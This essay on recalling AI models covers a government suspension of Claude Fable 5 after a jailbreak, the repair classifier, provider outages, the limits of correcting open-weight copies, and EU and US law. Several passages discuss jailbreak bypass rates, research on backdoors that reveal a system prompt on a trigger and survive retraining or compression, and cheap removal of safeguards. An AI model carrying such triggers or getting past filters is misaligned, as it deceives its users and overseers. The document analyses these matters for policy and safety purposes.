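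Much of the disagreement is about whether to judge a bypass by what it has already exposed or by what the model behind it could do. The published evidence supports Anthropic's position on what this bypass exposed. The government's case is stronger if one partial bypass makes a more serious one likely. But that argument applies to any powerful model with imperfect safeguards, so it doesn't explain why this finding justified an immediate shutdown.

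Anthropic has since begun drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on four things:

1. how far it takes the user beyond existing tools;
2. how many different kinds of attack it helps with;
3. how little effort it takes to turn into an attack;
4. how easily other people could find it.

If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon finding would score low on the first criterion of the company's scale. Anthropic proposed the scale after the dispute, so a low score is hardly independent support for its position. A scale that everyone had accepted beforehand would still have been useful in June, when the company and the government had no agreed way to judge how serious the finding was.

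### A new filter and its false alarms

Anthropic repaired the safeguards by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that works as a filter. It blocks the technique described in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic tells the user and sends the request to the older Opus 4.8 instead.

Anthropic designed the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. This leaves a safety margin, so someone who gets slightly past the filter should still reach only harmless material. Anthropic had made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and it considers the Amazon finding a small intrusion into it.

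If the classifier had an independent 99% chance of blocking each attempt, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting at least one through. But that many blocked requests from one account should attract attention, and Anthropic says that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. Anthropic had also required customers to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days to study jailbreaks. In 2025, stricter privacy limits had slowed its engineers' search for bugs.

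The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Even a small increase matters when attacks are rare. Suppose people make a million coding requests a day, and 100 of them use the reported technique. If the classifier stopped 99 of those attacks and wrongly blocked an extra 1% of the other requests, it would block about 10,000 more harmless requests, so about 99% of the newly blocked requests would be harmless.

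Sending blocked requests to Opus 4.8 means these mistakes do less harm, because the user still gets an answer. This approach also depends on Anthropic being right about the danger. In the company's tests, Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, so rerouting requests blocks access to Fable 5's stronger abilities but not necessarily to the ability described in Amazon's report.

Users did not have to install the new classifier. Anyone who regained access through Anthropic had it from their first request, and no recall of privately owned vehicles has matched that. But a repair that reaches everyone can still be incomplete, as Waymo found with school buses, and the 99% figure covers only one technique.

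Some users complained within days that Fable 5 had become worse. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that they objected to restricted coding tasks and blocked answers to basic biology questions. The new classifier could explain the coding complaints. The biology complaints may have another cause, since Fable 5 already had biology filters at its first release. Anthropic promised to get better at telling misuse from legitimate work.

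The 18 days don't reliably show how long such a repair takes, because Anthropic was also negotiating with the government while it worked on the classifier. It promised officials earlier access to new models and faster warnings about jailbreaks. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote of ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests, which suggests that the government wanted more than a better classifier.

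### What customers lost

Active sessions with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ended, and new requests went to older models, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic blocks all public access to Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. The law firm Steptoe warned that teams that standardise on one model could lose it indefinitely and without notice, and advised firms not to rely on a single tool for anything critical.

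The simplest fallback was another Claude model, because the order didn't affect the others. In *Anthropic Pulled Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a post on DEV Community, one developer describes moving automated work to Opus 4.8 and reports that no projects stalled. The developer also reports using Fable 5 for six days, when it had been public for only three, so the post isn't reliable on every point. But Fable 5's recent release probably did make switching easier, because most customers would still have had the instructions and tests they had used with an older model the week before.

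Mythos 5's users had less choice, because they had received it for work that Anthropic considered beyond its other models. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the open letter objected that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". Approved US organisations waited two weeks for its return, and other partners waited longer. The shutdown itself weakened security, because any vulnerability these users would have found in that time stayed open to attackers.

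### When the backup fails too

Falling back on an older model works when the trouble is confined to the newest one, but not when the developer's servers or network connections fail. On 23 July 2026, for example, some users of ChatGPT, OpenAI's coding tool Codex and its service for developers had errors for nearly seven hours. OpenAI traced the problem to failed network maintenance at an infrastructure provider, which disrupted traffic in and out of one region. After an initial recovery, the provider's automatic protection against floods of hostile traffic disrupted service again, perhaps because it wrongly classified returning customers' traffic as an attack. Two days later, an incompatible configuration update by OpenAI itself caused two shorter outages.

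Customers can guard against failures like these by keeping an account with a second developer. But on 3 September 2026, Claude, ChatGPT and xAI's chatbot Grok all failed on the same morning. Walker (2026) points out in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages at each are common, but it is unusual for all three to go down at once.

eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* reports that Claude and Grok began having problems within minutes of each other, shortly after 9:25 a.m. Eastern time. ChatGPT followed at 10:43. Each company gave its own explanation, collected in Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026):

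| Company | Published cause | Length of the disruption |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI, as xAI is now known | Outage at its computing centre in Memphis | 3 hours 37 minutes |
| Anthropic | An infrastructure issue | Nearly 3 hours |
| OpenAI | A routing error | 34 minutes, then a second period of errors |

SpaceXAI apologised to the "compute partners" affected by its outage. Anthropic appears to be one of them, since ITPro describes an agreement for it to rent all the capacity of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre. A shared data centre would explain why Claude and Grok failed at almost the same time. But Anthropic also uses other companies' infrastructure, and Xinhua found no public confirmation that any of the outages shared a cause.

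It would be surprising if all three services had problems at once purely by chance. If each were down 1% of the time, independently of the others, all three would be down together for about 32 seconds a year. On 3 September their problems overlapped for at least 34 minutes. They could still have failed for separate reasons, because heavy traffic and engineers' changes can both cause outages, and both are more likely on a weekday morning than on a Sunday night.

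Some people on X suggested that users who had lost Claude and Grok overloaded ChatGPT. Nobody has shown that this happened, and OpenAI's routing error may have had nothing to do with it. But such an overload could happen, because a backup that works for one customer may not work when every customer turns to it at once. If three services of equal size each run at 70% of capacity and one fails, the other two would each have to run at 105% to serve everybody. If two fail, the last one would have to run at 210%.

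The central repairs again left a little work for individual users. OpenAI warned that some people who controlled Codex from a phone might have to pair the phone again. Duke OIT's *AI* (2026), the university's service log, confirmed at 2:33 p.m. that the OpenAI trouble had ended, almost an hour and a half after the last recovery time eWeek reported.

A customer choosing a backup AI service needs to know what it shares with the main one, because two companies with different models can still rent servers in the same building. An analyst quoted by ITPro called for providers to be more open about failures. Without that openness, a customer may learn that two services share a data centre only when both stop.

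Microsoft's email outage in November 2026, which began with a defect in its own servers, exposed another shared dependency. It disrupted the connectors that Claude and ChatGPT use to reach a person's Microsoft email and files. *Friday the 13th delivers tech horror show* (Mawson, 2026) describes intermittent failures in both Claude and ChatGPT, but the companies' own statements, relayed by the Chinese news report *微软突发，大面积宕机* (证券时报, 2026), mention only the connectors. The models themselves apparently kept running, but they couldn't help with email when they couldn't open the mailbox. Switching from Claude to ChatGPT would not have helped, because both needed access to the same mailbox.

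The usefulness of each fallback therefore depended on what had failed:

| Failure | Older model from the same developer | Model from another developer |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suspended | Worked for most tasks | Available |
| OpenAI's network trouble, 23 July | Little help | Available |
| Claude, Grok and ChatGPT, 3 September | Little help | Unreliable while the outages overlapped |
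| Microsoft 365 connectors, November | No help with email | No help with email |

During an outage that affected Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, University of Iowa ITS advised people to use alternative tools for critical tasks. For someone who needs to read a contract that day, the best alternative may be a copy saved on their own computer.

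## What can a developer do about open-weight copies?

A model saved on someone's own computer doesn't depend on its developer's servers, so it keeps working when they fail, but the developer also can't correct it. The developer can stop distributing a faulty version, warn people and publish a better one, but whoever holds a copy decides whether to change it.

### From one upload to thousands of versions

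Developers usually publish open weights on a model hub, a website for sharing models. The best-known hub is Hugging Face. From there, copies spread in several ways:

- Some people upload the same files elsewhere, creating mirrors.
- Others compress the model by storing its numbers less precisely, so that it fits on a cheaper computer.
- Others make derivative models, which people can then alter again.
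- Companies build any of these versions into products, and customers may not know which model is inside.
- Some copies end up on machines with no internet connection.

For example, Alibaba published the model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, and a group called Unsloth compressed it. The programmer Willison then ran Unsloth's version on a small desktop machine. If Alibaba corrected the model, Unsloth would have to compress it again, and Willison would have to download the new version.

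Qwen is the most downloaded family of open-weight models, but the counts differ widely. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reports Alibaba's figures, and TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* compares them with Hugging Face's.

| | Alibaba | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads | Over 3 billion in six months | 2,045 million in 2026, up to August |
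| Derivative models | Over 300,000 | 151,448 |

Hugging Face counts only activity on its own hub, and Alibaba also distributes models through its own platform, ModelScope. Definitions probably affect the counts too. In March, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives, or more than 200,000 if it included every model tagged "Qwen".

People added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026, according to Hugging Face's August report, as quoted by Constellation Research. At that rate, if Alibaba took 60 days to correct a fault throughout the Qwen family, people would publish another 11,000 to 13,000 derivatives before the correction was ready.

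Alibaba made very few of these versions itself. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports that the hub held 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a file format popular for running compressed models on personal computers. Alibaba's Qwen team had published 54 of them.

Download counts don't show how many copies exist. Automated systems fetch the same small model repeatedly, and a company can download a model once and install it on a thousand machines. So unlike a carmaker running a recall, a developer that releases a corrected model can't calculate what share of copies have been replaced.

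### A correction that nobody has to install

Open weights are files of numbers with no built-in way to receive updates from the developer. The developer can only release a corrected version as a new product, which each holder can ignore.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company can't revoke access to those models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with the flattering version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI could roll back. People were downloading the larger gpt-oss model more than 3 million times a month.

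If a program fetches a model from the hub every time it starts, the developer can still update that copy by replacing the file on the hub. But this works only while the program's owner leaves it set up that way. Many companies stay on one version because a new one could break a product they have already tested.

Derivatives are harder to correct. Their makers would have to repeat their own training, starting from the corrected model, and test the result, and some will have lost interest or deleted the data. Suppose half of the makers do this, half of the people who compressed the derivatives compress the new versions, and half of the users switch. Only one in eight copies at the end of that chain would have the correction.

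### How a fault passes to derivative models

Further training usually leaves most of a model unchanged. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research which found that it typically adds a thin "wrapper" over the model's existing abilities. A fault in the original model can therefore survive, even if the new model does a completely different job.

*MetaBackdoor* (2026) tested this with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The researchers trained a model to reveal its confidential system prompt when it received the trigger, then retrained it on an unrelated task, sorting news articles by subject. The trigger still worked about 40% of the time after the retraining.

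A company that checked only whether its news sorter worked would not have found the problem. The retrained model sorted 91.55% of articles correctly, against 91.68% for a model built the same way from a clean original.

The retraining weakened the backdoor, and a different task or more data might have weakened it further. But more clean data doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) found that one persisted through retraining on data from the original source with every malicious example removed.

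These researchers planted their faults, but there is also some evidence that derivatives inherit ordinary weaknesses. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that prompts designed to attack a base model work better on its derivatives than prompts designed to attack unrelated models do.

Altering a model can also create or expose a fault. Casper and colleagues point out that even harmless-looking training can weaken a model's safeguards. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which a planted fault was inactive in the uploaded model but became active after compression. So a developer or hub that tested only the original file could miss a fault that affects people running compressed copies.

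### Microsoft's withdrawal of WizardLM-2

Microsoft researchers released WizardLM-2 on 15 April 2024 and deleted it within hours. In a post reproduced by Android Authority, they apologised that they had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, which checks for insults, threats and similar output. But several people had already downloaded the model and re-uploaded it to Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*.

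The deletion also drew attention to the model. The hosting company OctoAI described a surge of interest from Reddit users who presumed the model was toxic. In *Mirrors of deleted WizardLM models*, posted on 26 April, ethanc8 (2024) listed places to get the team's deleted models and asked people for more copies from their hard disks. ethanc8 had not verified that the mirrors matched the originals, and advised caution. With the official files gone, users had no easy way to check, so the withdrawal may have made it easier to pass off an altered copy as genuine.

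OctoAI kept offering WizardLM-2 to its customers under the name "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", so anyone searching for hosts by the model's usual name could have missed it. OctoAI also had a testing company, Vijil, run a toxicity test. WizardLM-2 scored 98.33 and the model it was built from scored 89.46, with higher scores being better. OctoAI had a commercial interest in a good result, but the test gave it some reason to keep the model available.

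People kept downloading the model from these copies. Hugging Face's *WizardLM 2 8x22B*, the page for one user's upload, shows 9,808 downloads in one month. Companies also kept hosting it. OpenRouter passes customers' requests to many companies that host models, and its page *WizardLM-2 8x22B* states that none of them has served the model since 18 November 2026, 31 months after Microsoft withdrew it. OpenRouter gives no reason, but customers had probably moved to newer models.

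The WizardLM-2 case is a weak test of how hubs and hosts would treat a dangerous model, because Microsoft had skipped a check and nobody had shown that the model did serious harm. Hubs might remove copies much more thoroughly if a model were helping people make weapons. But they could not remove the copies on people's own disks, and anyone with a copy could upload it again.

### Which copies each remedy reaches

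A hosted copy runs on a company's servers and answers requests from its customers. A private copy runs on a machine its user owns or rents.

| Remedy | Hosted copies reached | Private copies reached |
|---|---|---|
| Removal from a hub | None directly, because hosts already have the files | None that already exist, but fewer new ones |
| Requests to hosting companies | Those at companies that agree | None |
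| Licence terms | Those at companies the developer can identify and is willing to sue | Very few |
| Public warning | Probably most | Those whose holders hear it and act |
| Better replacement | Those whose hosts switch | Those whose holders switch |
| Added filters | All those at a host that adds them | Those whose holders add them and leave them on |

A hub can easily find exact copies of a file, but a compressed or retrained version is a different file, and its publisher doesn't always name the model it came from. Researchers are developing ways to infer this ancestry from the models themselves. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* uses the fact that training makes a model better at predicting the text it was trained on. A derivative should keep some of that improvement, which can reveal its parent. A hub could use a method like this to find the descendants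 of a faulty model, though testing and tracing millions of models would be expensive.

Hubs can also warn users, hide a model from search results or suspend an account. Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang point out in *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* that these measures work better on people who upload models than on people who download them, because enforcement depends on user accounts.

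A hosting company has much more control and can do almost everything a developer can do with its own served model. But it doesn't have to act at the developer's request, and some of its customers may have chosen it because it offers models that others have dropped.

Licences are also weak, because usually only the rights holder or its agent can enforce them, and it first has to find out who is breaking the terms. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence explicitly prohibited. WizardLM-2 was released under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people redistribute a model and doesn't let the developer withdraw that permission. A stricter licence would give a developer more legal power over companies, but Srikumar and colleagues warn that it may push users towards models with fewer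 restrictions.

A developer can issue a public warning without anyone's cooperation, but has no list of holders to send it to. The Heartbleed researchers could scan the internet for unpatched servers and email the people who ran them, but a model on a private machine usually can't be detected from outside. Attackers can also use a detailed warning to exploit the copies that remain, as they can with any unpatched software.

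A better replacement attracts people who would never read a warning about the old model. Hugging Face puts the average period of engagement with an open model at about six weeks, but old models can stay in use for years. According to The AI Wire, 13 of the 25 most downloaded models in 2026 dated from 2022, and none was from 2026. Someone whose small model already works inside a larger program has little reason to look for a new one.

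People who run a model can also fix it without waiting for the developer. Meta publishes Llama Guard, a separate model that can filter requests and answers. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) describes a patch for restoring safeguards in a derivative model without retraining it. An organisation that reuses somebody else's derivative has to decide whether to deploy, block or patch it, often without knowing exactly how its maker trained it.

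All these remedies are voluntary, so they depend on what the holder wants. A clinic whose model gives wrong drug doses will want a correction, but a criminal whose model helps write malware will keep the old version and turn off any filter. Casper and colleagues call turning off a filter trivial for anyone with the weights, and they report that people have already trained thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

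### How much use is hosted?

If most people used open-weight models through a few hosting companies, a developer could limit much of the harm by contacting those companies. Srikumar and colleagues concluded in 2024 that it was unclear how much people preferred cloud versions, and it is still unclear from more recent figures.

Hosted use is large. Open Source For You's *Alibaba's Qwen Surpasses 3 Billion Downloads Globally* reports that models on OpenRouter processed 69 trillion tokens in the week of 3–9 August 2026, 34.25 trillion of them by Chinese models, many of which have open weights. But the total includes closed models, OpenRouter is only one service, and there is no comparable count of tokens processed on private machines.

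The most capable models, whose misuse could do the most damage, are probably hosted more often than small ones, which run easily on a laptop. WizardLM-2 has 141 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. At two bytes each, they take up 282 gigabytes, far more memory than an ordinary computer has. The AI Wire reports that models with more than 100 billion parameters account for 1% of all downloads from Hugging Face, while those with fewer than 1 billion account for 83%.

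Compression weakens that pattern. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, WizardLM-2 needs about 70 gigabytes, which some desktop machines can hold. Companies can also rent a server and run their own copy on it. The cloud provider could switch that server off, but it may not know which model is running there.

How much a faulty model is still used after a replacement is available depends heavily on the split between hosted and private use. In an invented example, hosts that handle 90% of hosted use agree to replace the model, and people responsible for 20% of private use switch on their own. The faulty version then still accounts for 31% of all use if 70% of use is hosted, and 59% if only 30% is hosted.

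### When the weights of a served model leak

A developer that never publishes its weights can still lose control of them. In February 2023, Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted the weights on a public forum. After a leak, the developer can correct the copy on its own servers but not the copies other people have downloaded.

A leaked copy may also have fewer protections than the served version. Anyone who stole the weights of Claude Fable 5, for example, could run them without the filter that Anthropic added after the June 2026 shutdown.

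Unlike a company that published its weights deliberately, a developer whose weights were stolen never gave anyone permission to share them, so it has a stronger claim when it asks hubs and hosts to remove copies. Such requests would probably keep reputable companies from offering the model, but they would do little about private copies. Protecting a served model's weights from theft therefore also keeps later corrections possible.

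### What has to happen before release

A developer can find and repair faults in a served model after releasing it, but has to do much more of that work before release if the weights are open.

A developer can test altered versions of a model before releasing it. Testing only the original isn't enough, because other people will change it. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained versions of the larger model to be more dangerous in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Its internal safety group concluded that even these versions did not reach the company's threshold for "High" capability. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes this approach, which OpenAI calls malicious fine-tuning.

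OpenAI also asked whether the release would noticeably advance what people could do in biology with open models. On most tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well. This is a reasonable argument for a single release, but if every developer relies on it, each can release a model slightly more capable than the last, and the total increase could be large.

Few developers do such tests. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported them before release. No standard method exists yet, although *TamperBench* (2026) proposes a benchmark for safety under this kind of tampering. Tests can also use only the methods that exist at the time, so OpenAI's 2025 tests of gpt-oss could not cover retraining methods developed later.

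**Filtering the training data.** Developers can remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests leaves the knowledge in the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, and the resulting models resisted relearning the missing subject through thousands of steps of further training on it.

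The training-data filter in *Deep Ignorance* also removed many harmless documents, and the models could still answer dangerous questions when given a textbook or scientific paper containing the information. Filtering seems to work best for whole areas of science and less well for general behaviour such as toxicity. It is hard to apply to cybersecurity because defenders and attackers need much of the same knowledge. OpenAI filtered the data for gpt-oss, but Casper and colleagues report that the filtering was ineffective.

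A developer can stage access by hosting the model on its own servers for a few months before publishing the weights, while it can still correct faults for everyone. If a fault appears in one conversation in a million and the trial has 50,000 conversations a day, the fault should appear about three times in 60 days. Somebody still has to notice it, and Anthropic took weeks to identify faults that affected far more conversations than that.

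A trial can also miss faults that appear only after people alter the model. The developer could let some users retrain the model on its servers during the trial and watch what they do with it. Giving the weights to more groups would make a leak more likely, as Meta found with LLaMA.

A developer can also publish only part of the model and keep the rest on its own servers. Users can't run the published part alone, so the developer can still change or withdraw the model. But the two parts have to exchange data constantly, which slows the model down, and if the withheld part is small, attackers may be able to reconstruct it. Such a model also isn't really open-weight, so Casper and colleagues treat this as a step before full release.

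**Safeguards that resist removal.** Researchers are trying to train models so that later training can't easily undo their safeguards. Ordinary safeguards can fail within dozens of training steps. Papers proposing stronger methods often report that the safeguards survive training on thousands of examples, but the best last only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. Some of these methods also make the model worse at ordinary tasks.

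Even a safeguard that survived thousands of training steps might not delay an attacker for long. Casper and colleagues estimate that this much training may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The attacker also needs suitable data, which could be a bigger obstacle, but nobody knows by how much. These safeguards may be more useful against accidental removal, since a company that retrains a model for customer service isn't trying to remove them.

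Özcan and colleagues want developers to open a model in stages as they gather evidence that it is safe. They acknowledge there are no common standards for deciding when a model is safe. One company can therefore hold back a model it considers too dangerous while another publishes a similar one after very little testing.

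## Can the law require an AI model to be recalled?

European Union law can require a recall. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to ask a developer to recall a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many kinds of task) and to fine the developer if it refuses. But the developer of an open-weight model can't bring back copies that people have already downloaded.

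### What counts as a recall

The EU's AI Act distinguishes a model from a system, which is the product that someone builds around a model, such as a chatbot. The definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page cover only systems:

- Withdrawal is any measure that aims to stop a system in the supply chain from being supplied on the market.
- Recall is any measure that aims to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable it after organisations have received it.

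Microsoft's deletion of WizardLM-2 was roughly a withdrawal, because it ended official downloads but left existing copies working. When Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5, it in effect withdrew and recalled the model at once, because this ended both new and existing use.

Both definitions require only an aim, so a developer that asked everyone to delete a model might have carried out a recall even if nobody complied. The Act doesn't define the recall of a model, so regulators would probably apply its definition for AI systems.

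### Which EU powers apply in late 2026

The broadest duty doesn't apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Article 20* page, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, without waiting for an order. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name.

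The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed that duty because standards and national enforcement bodies weren't ready. The duty now starts on 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, such as biometric identification, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

The power over general-purpose models does apply. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall its model "where necessary and appropriate". A provider that ignores the request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the Commission's *Article 101* page. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. For any company with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum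 is €15 million, which could bankrupt a small one.

The European Commission says its first choice is technical talks with developers, so a recall request would probably come late in a dispute. It can move faster under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which lets it keep a model off the market when there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence at first sight shows that the provider has broken the Act.

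Political pressure may also make the Commission cautious. The Next Web reports that President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law.

National authorities have a separate power over systems, which applies from 2 August 2026 according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*. If a risky system breaks the Act, they can order any company in the supply chain, or any organisation using the system, to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. When a developer builds a product on its own model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the Commission's AI Office generally has this power instead. The authority must find a breach first, and the high-risk rules don't apply yet, so for now the power is mainly useful against banned practices and breaches of the transparency rules.

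An EU ban that took effect on 2 December 2026 covers AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider whose system isn't intended for this can still break the law if the system foreseeably produces such material and lacks reasonable safeguards, including ways to correct misuse that people report. According to the regulation's preamble, corrections should be reasonable for the way the provider released the system, for example as open source. This suggests that lawmakers expect less correction from a provider that no longer controls the copies.

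The ban may be stricter about what providers do before an open release. It applies to images that people can produce "without requiring significant technical modification". If a court decided that cheap retraining wasn't a significant modification, a provider could break the law by releasing an open-weight system whose safeguards can be removed that way.

### Whom an order could bind

The table shows who would have to obey each kind of EU order if an open-weight model turned out to be dangerous after a million downloads.

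| Who has a copy | Request to recall the model | Order to recall a system built on it |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Yes | Yes, if it also supplies the system |
| Company that publishes a retrained version | Only if it counts as the provider of a new model | Yes, if it supplies a system |
| Model hub | No, unless it is also the provider | Probably only if it distributes complete systems |
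| Business that uses the model in its work | No | Yes |
| Person who runs it at home for private use | No | No |

The Commission would have to send its request to the developer, which can't reach most of the copies. A national authority could order a business to stop using a system, but it would have to find that business first. This might work for a large hosting company or a hospital, but it would be hopeless for thousands of small firms that don't advertise which model they use. Such an order also wouldn't affect anyone outside the EU.

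The law is less clear about people who retrain models. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) points out that the Commission's guidelines don't clearly define an AI model, so it can be unclear whether a modified model has a new provider and who that is. The original developer and the company that retrained the model could each argue that the other was responsible for a recall.

A developer might try to solve this with a licence that requires users to delete the model on request, but it could then lose its open-source exemption from some of the Act's obligations. The exemption applies only if people can freely use, modify and distribute the model. The law firm Orrick's guide *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) warns that extra contract terms could cause problems for open-source models. A deletion clause would also be hard to enforce against strangers.

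### California's shutdown clause

The California Legislature passed *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which would have required an off switch for some AI models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations and more than $100 million of computing to train, and some expensive modifications of them. Before training one, a developer would have had to be able to shut it down promptly.

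A "full shutdown" meant stopping the model's training and shutting down the copies and derivatives the developer controlled. The developer also had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, which would have been a useful precaution if hospitals or power companies depended on the model.

Legislators limited the clause to controlled copies because supporters of open models feared that it would make open releases impossible, since developers cannot promise to shut down copies on other people's computers. Scott Wiener, the senator behind the bill, promised to clarify that the clause covered only models in the developer's possession, according to Transformer's *Wiener*. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) assured open-source users that the models they downloaded would not contain "an immutable kill switch".

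In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the blogger thezvi reproduces an amendment that excluded models offered under a standard licence without negotiation, and argues that the bill was never meant to cover other people's copies. The committee's June summary still listed "a covered model" without saying that the developer had to control it. The version that passed in August added that condition.

Under this limit, a developer could reduce what it had to be able to shut down by publishing the weights. The bill addressed this by barring a developer from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it, or a derivative, would cause or materially enable mass casualties or a comparable disaster. Before release, the developer also had to test what people might do by modifying the model.

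Later state laws rely more on disclosure. SB 53, which California enacted in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. While the bill was in progress, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered making developers disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control, but stressed that this would not require them to have that ability. New York's RAISE Act, signed the same year, also relies on safety plans and incident reports, and neither law requires developers to be able to shut down their models.

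### An export order that worked like a recall

The US government's June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 relied on the Commerce Department's export controls, which restrict who may receive sensitive technology. It didn't depend on any AI safety law. Export controls can apply inside the United States too, because giving a foreign national access to controlled technology there can count as an export, known as a "deemed export".

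Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known US use of export controls against a specific frontier model on national security grounds. The law firm warned customers that they might also have to block indirect access. For example, a company whose sales software automatically sent requests to Fable 5 could give foreign employees access even if no one opened Claude.

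Greenberg Traurig identified the general authority behind the order but no specific statute or regulation. Outsiders therefore can't easily judge whether the order was lawful, or what another developer would have to do to avoid a similar order.

Export controls are also a poor substitute for recall law, because they are meant to keep technology from certain people, not to get a faulty product repaired. A carmaker announcing a recall has to describe the defect and the remedy. The EU's procedure gives a developer at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings before it can be fined, although an emergency ban can come sooner. Anthropic had to negotiate the terms of Fable 5's return while the model was offline.

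If Anthropic had published the weights, a similar order could have stopped new downloads from Anthropic but not the use of copies already abroad.

### Offering a repair and accepting one

US vehicle law requires the maker to offer a free repair but doesn't require most private owners to accept it. A duty on the developer is enough to recall a served model, but a recall that removed old copies of an open-weight model would also require a duty on the people who hold them.

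Australia imposed something close to that duty when it refused to register cars with unrepaired Takata airbags. This worked because a car needs registration and is hard to hide. Nobody registers a copy of an AI model, so enforcing a similar duty on private individuals would mean searching their computers. That would be a serious intrusion, and people could easily hide a copy on a spare drive.

A duty on hosting companies and large businesses is more realistic. They have addresses, customers and records, and most would rather replace a model than pay a fine. The EU's power over organisations that use risky systems already works roughly this way, but it covers only systems that don't comply with the Act.

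### Should open-weight developers have duties after release?

The best argument for requiring developers to warn people about a faulty open model and publish a corrected version is that they are best placed to do it. The developer has the training data and the original test results, and may be the only organisation that can afford to retrain the model. Without this duty, a developer could avoid the cost of correcting a model by publishing its weights, while a competitor that served its own model would still have to pay.

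Exempting open models could also undermine restrictions on closed ones. The Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) argues that holding back a dangerous closed model helps only until an open model catches up. It cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which puts the best closed model just 3.3% ahead of the best open one on a popular leaderboard.

Opponents argue that developers shouldn't be responsible for what they can't control. A letter about SB 1047 published by Mozilla (2024) compares an open model to a word processor, whose maker can't guarantee that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. Controlling what users do would require surveillance that harms their privacy. Representative Zoe Lofgren warned in another letter, on the House Science Committee Democrats' website, that holding developers liable for other people's misuse would lead them to release fewer open models. Smaller companies would suffer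 most, because they use advanced models they couldn't afford to build.

These objections are persuasive against a duty to prevent all misuse or recover every copy, but much weaker against a duty to warn and correct. The maker of a word processor can't stop people writing ransom notes, but it can fix a bug that destroys their documents. Wiener accepted part of the objection when he said that developers would not be liable for a model that someone else had significantly retrained.

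Even a modest duty needs an end date, because copies can last indefinitely and a small developer may close or move on to other work. US carmakers stop reporting on a recall after five years. A similar limit for AI models would make the cost of complying predictable, though some old models would still be in use when the duty ended.

The two sides differ more when the problem is a dangerous ability, because the people who want to misuse it won't install a correction. A duty that applies after release then achieves little, and the decision to publish matters far more. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models largely takes this approach. Özcan and colleagues explain that, because open models are hard to monitor after release, the code encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and telling downstream users about the risks.

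A duty of either kind also has to be enforceable against the developer. CEPS notes that leading open models come overwhelmingly from US and Chinese laboratories, and that the main platforms for sharing them are American. The EU can put pressure on a large company that sells services in Europe, but it has much less power over a foreign laboratory that gives its weights away and does no business there.

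## Which arrangement limits harm better?

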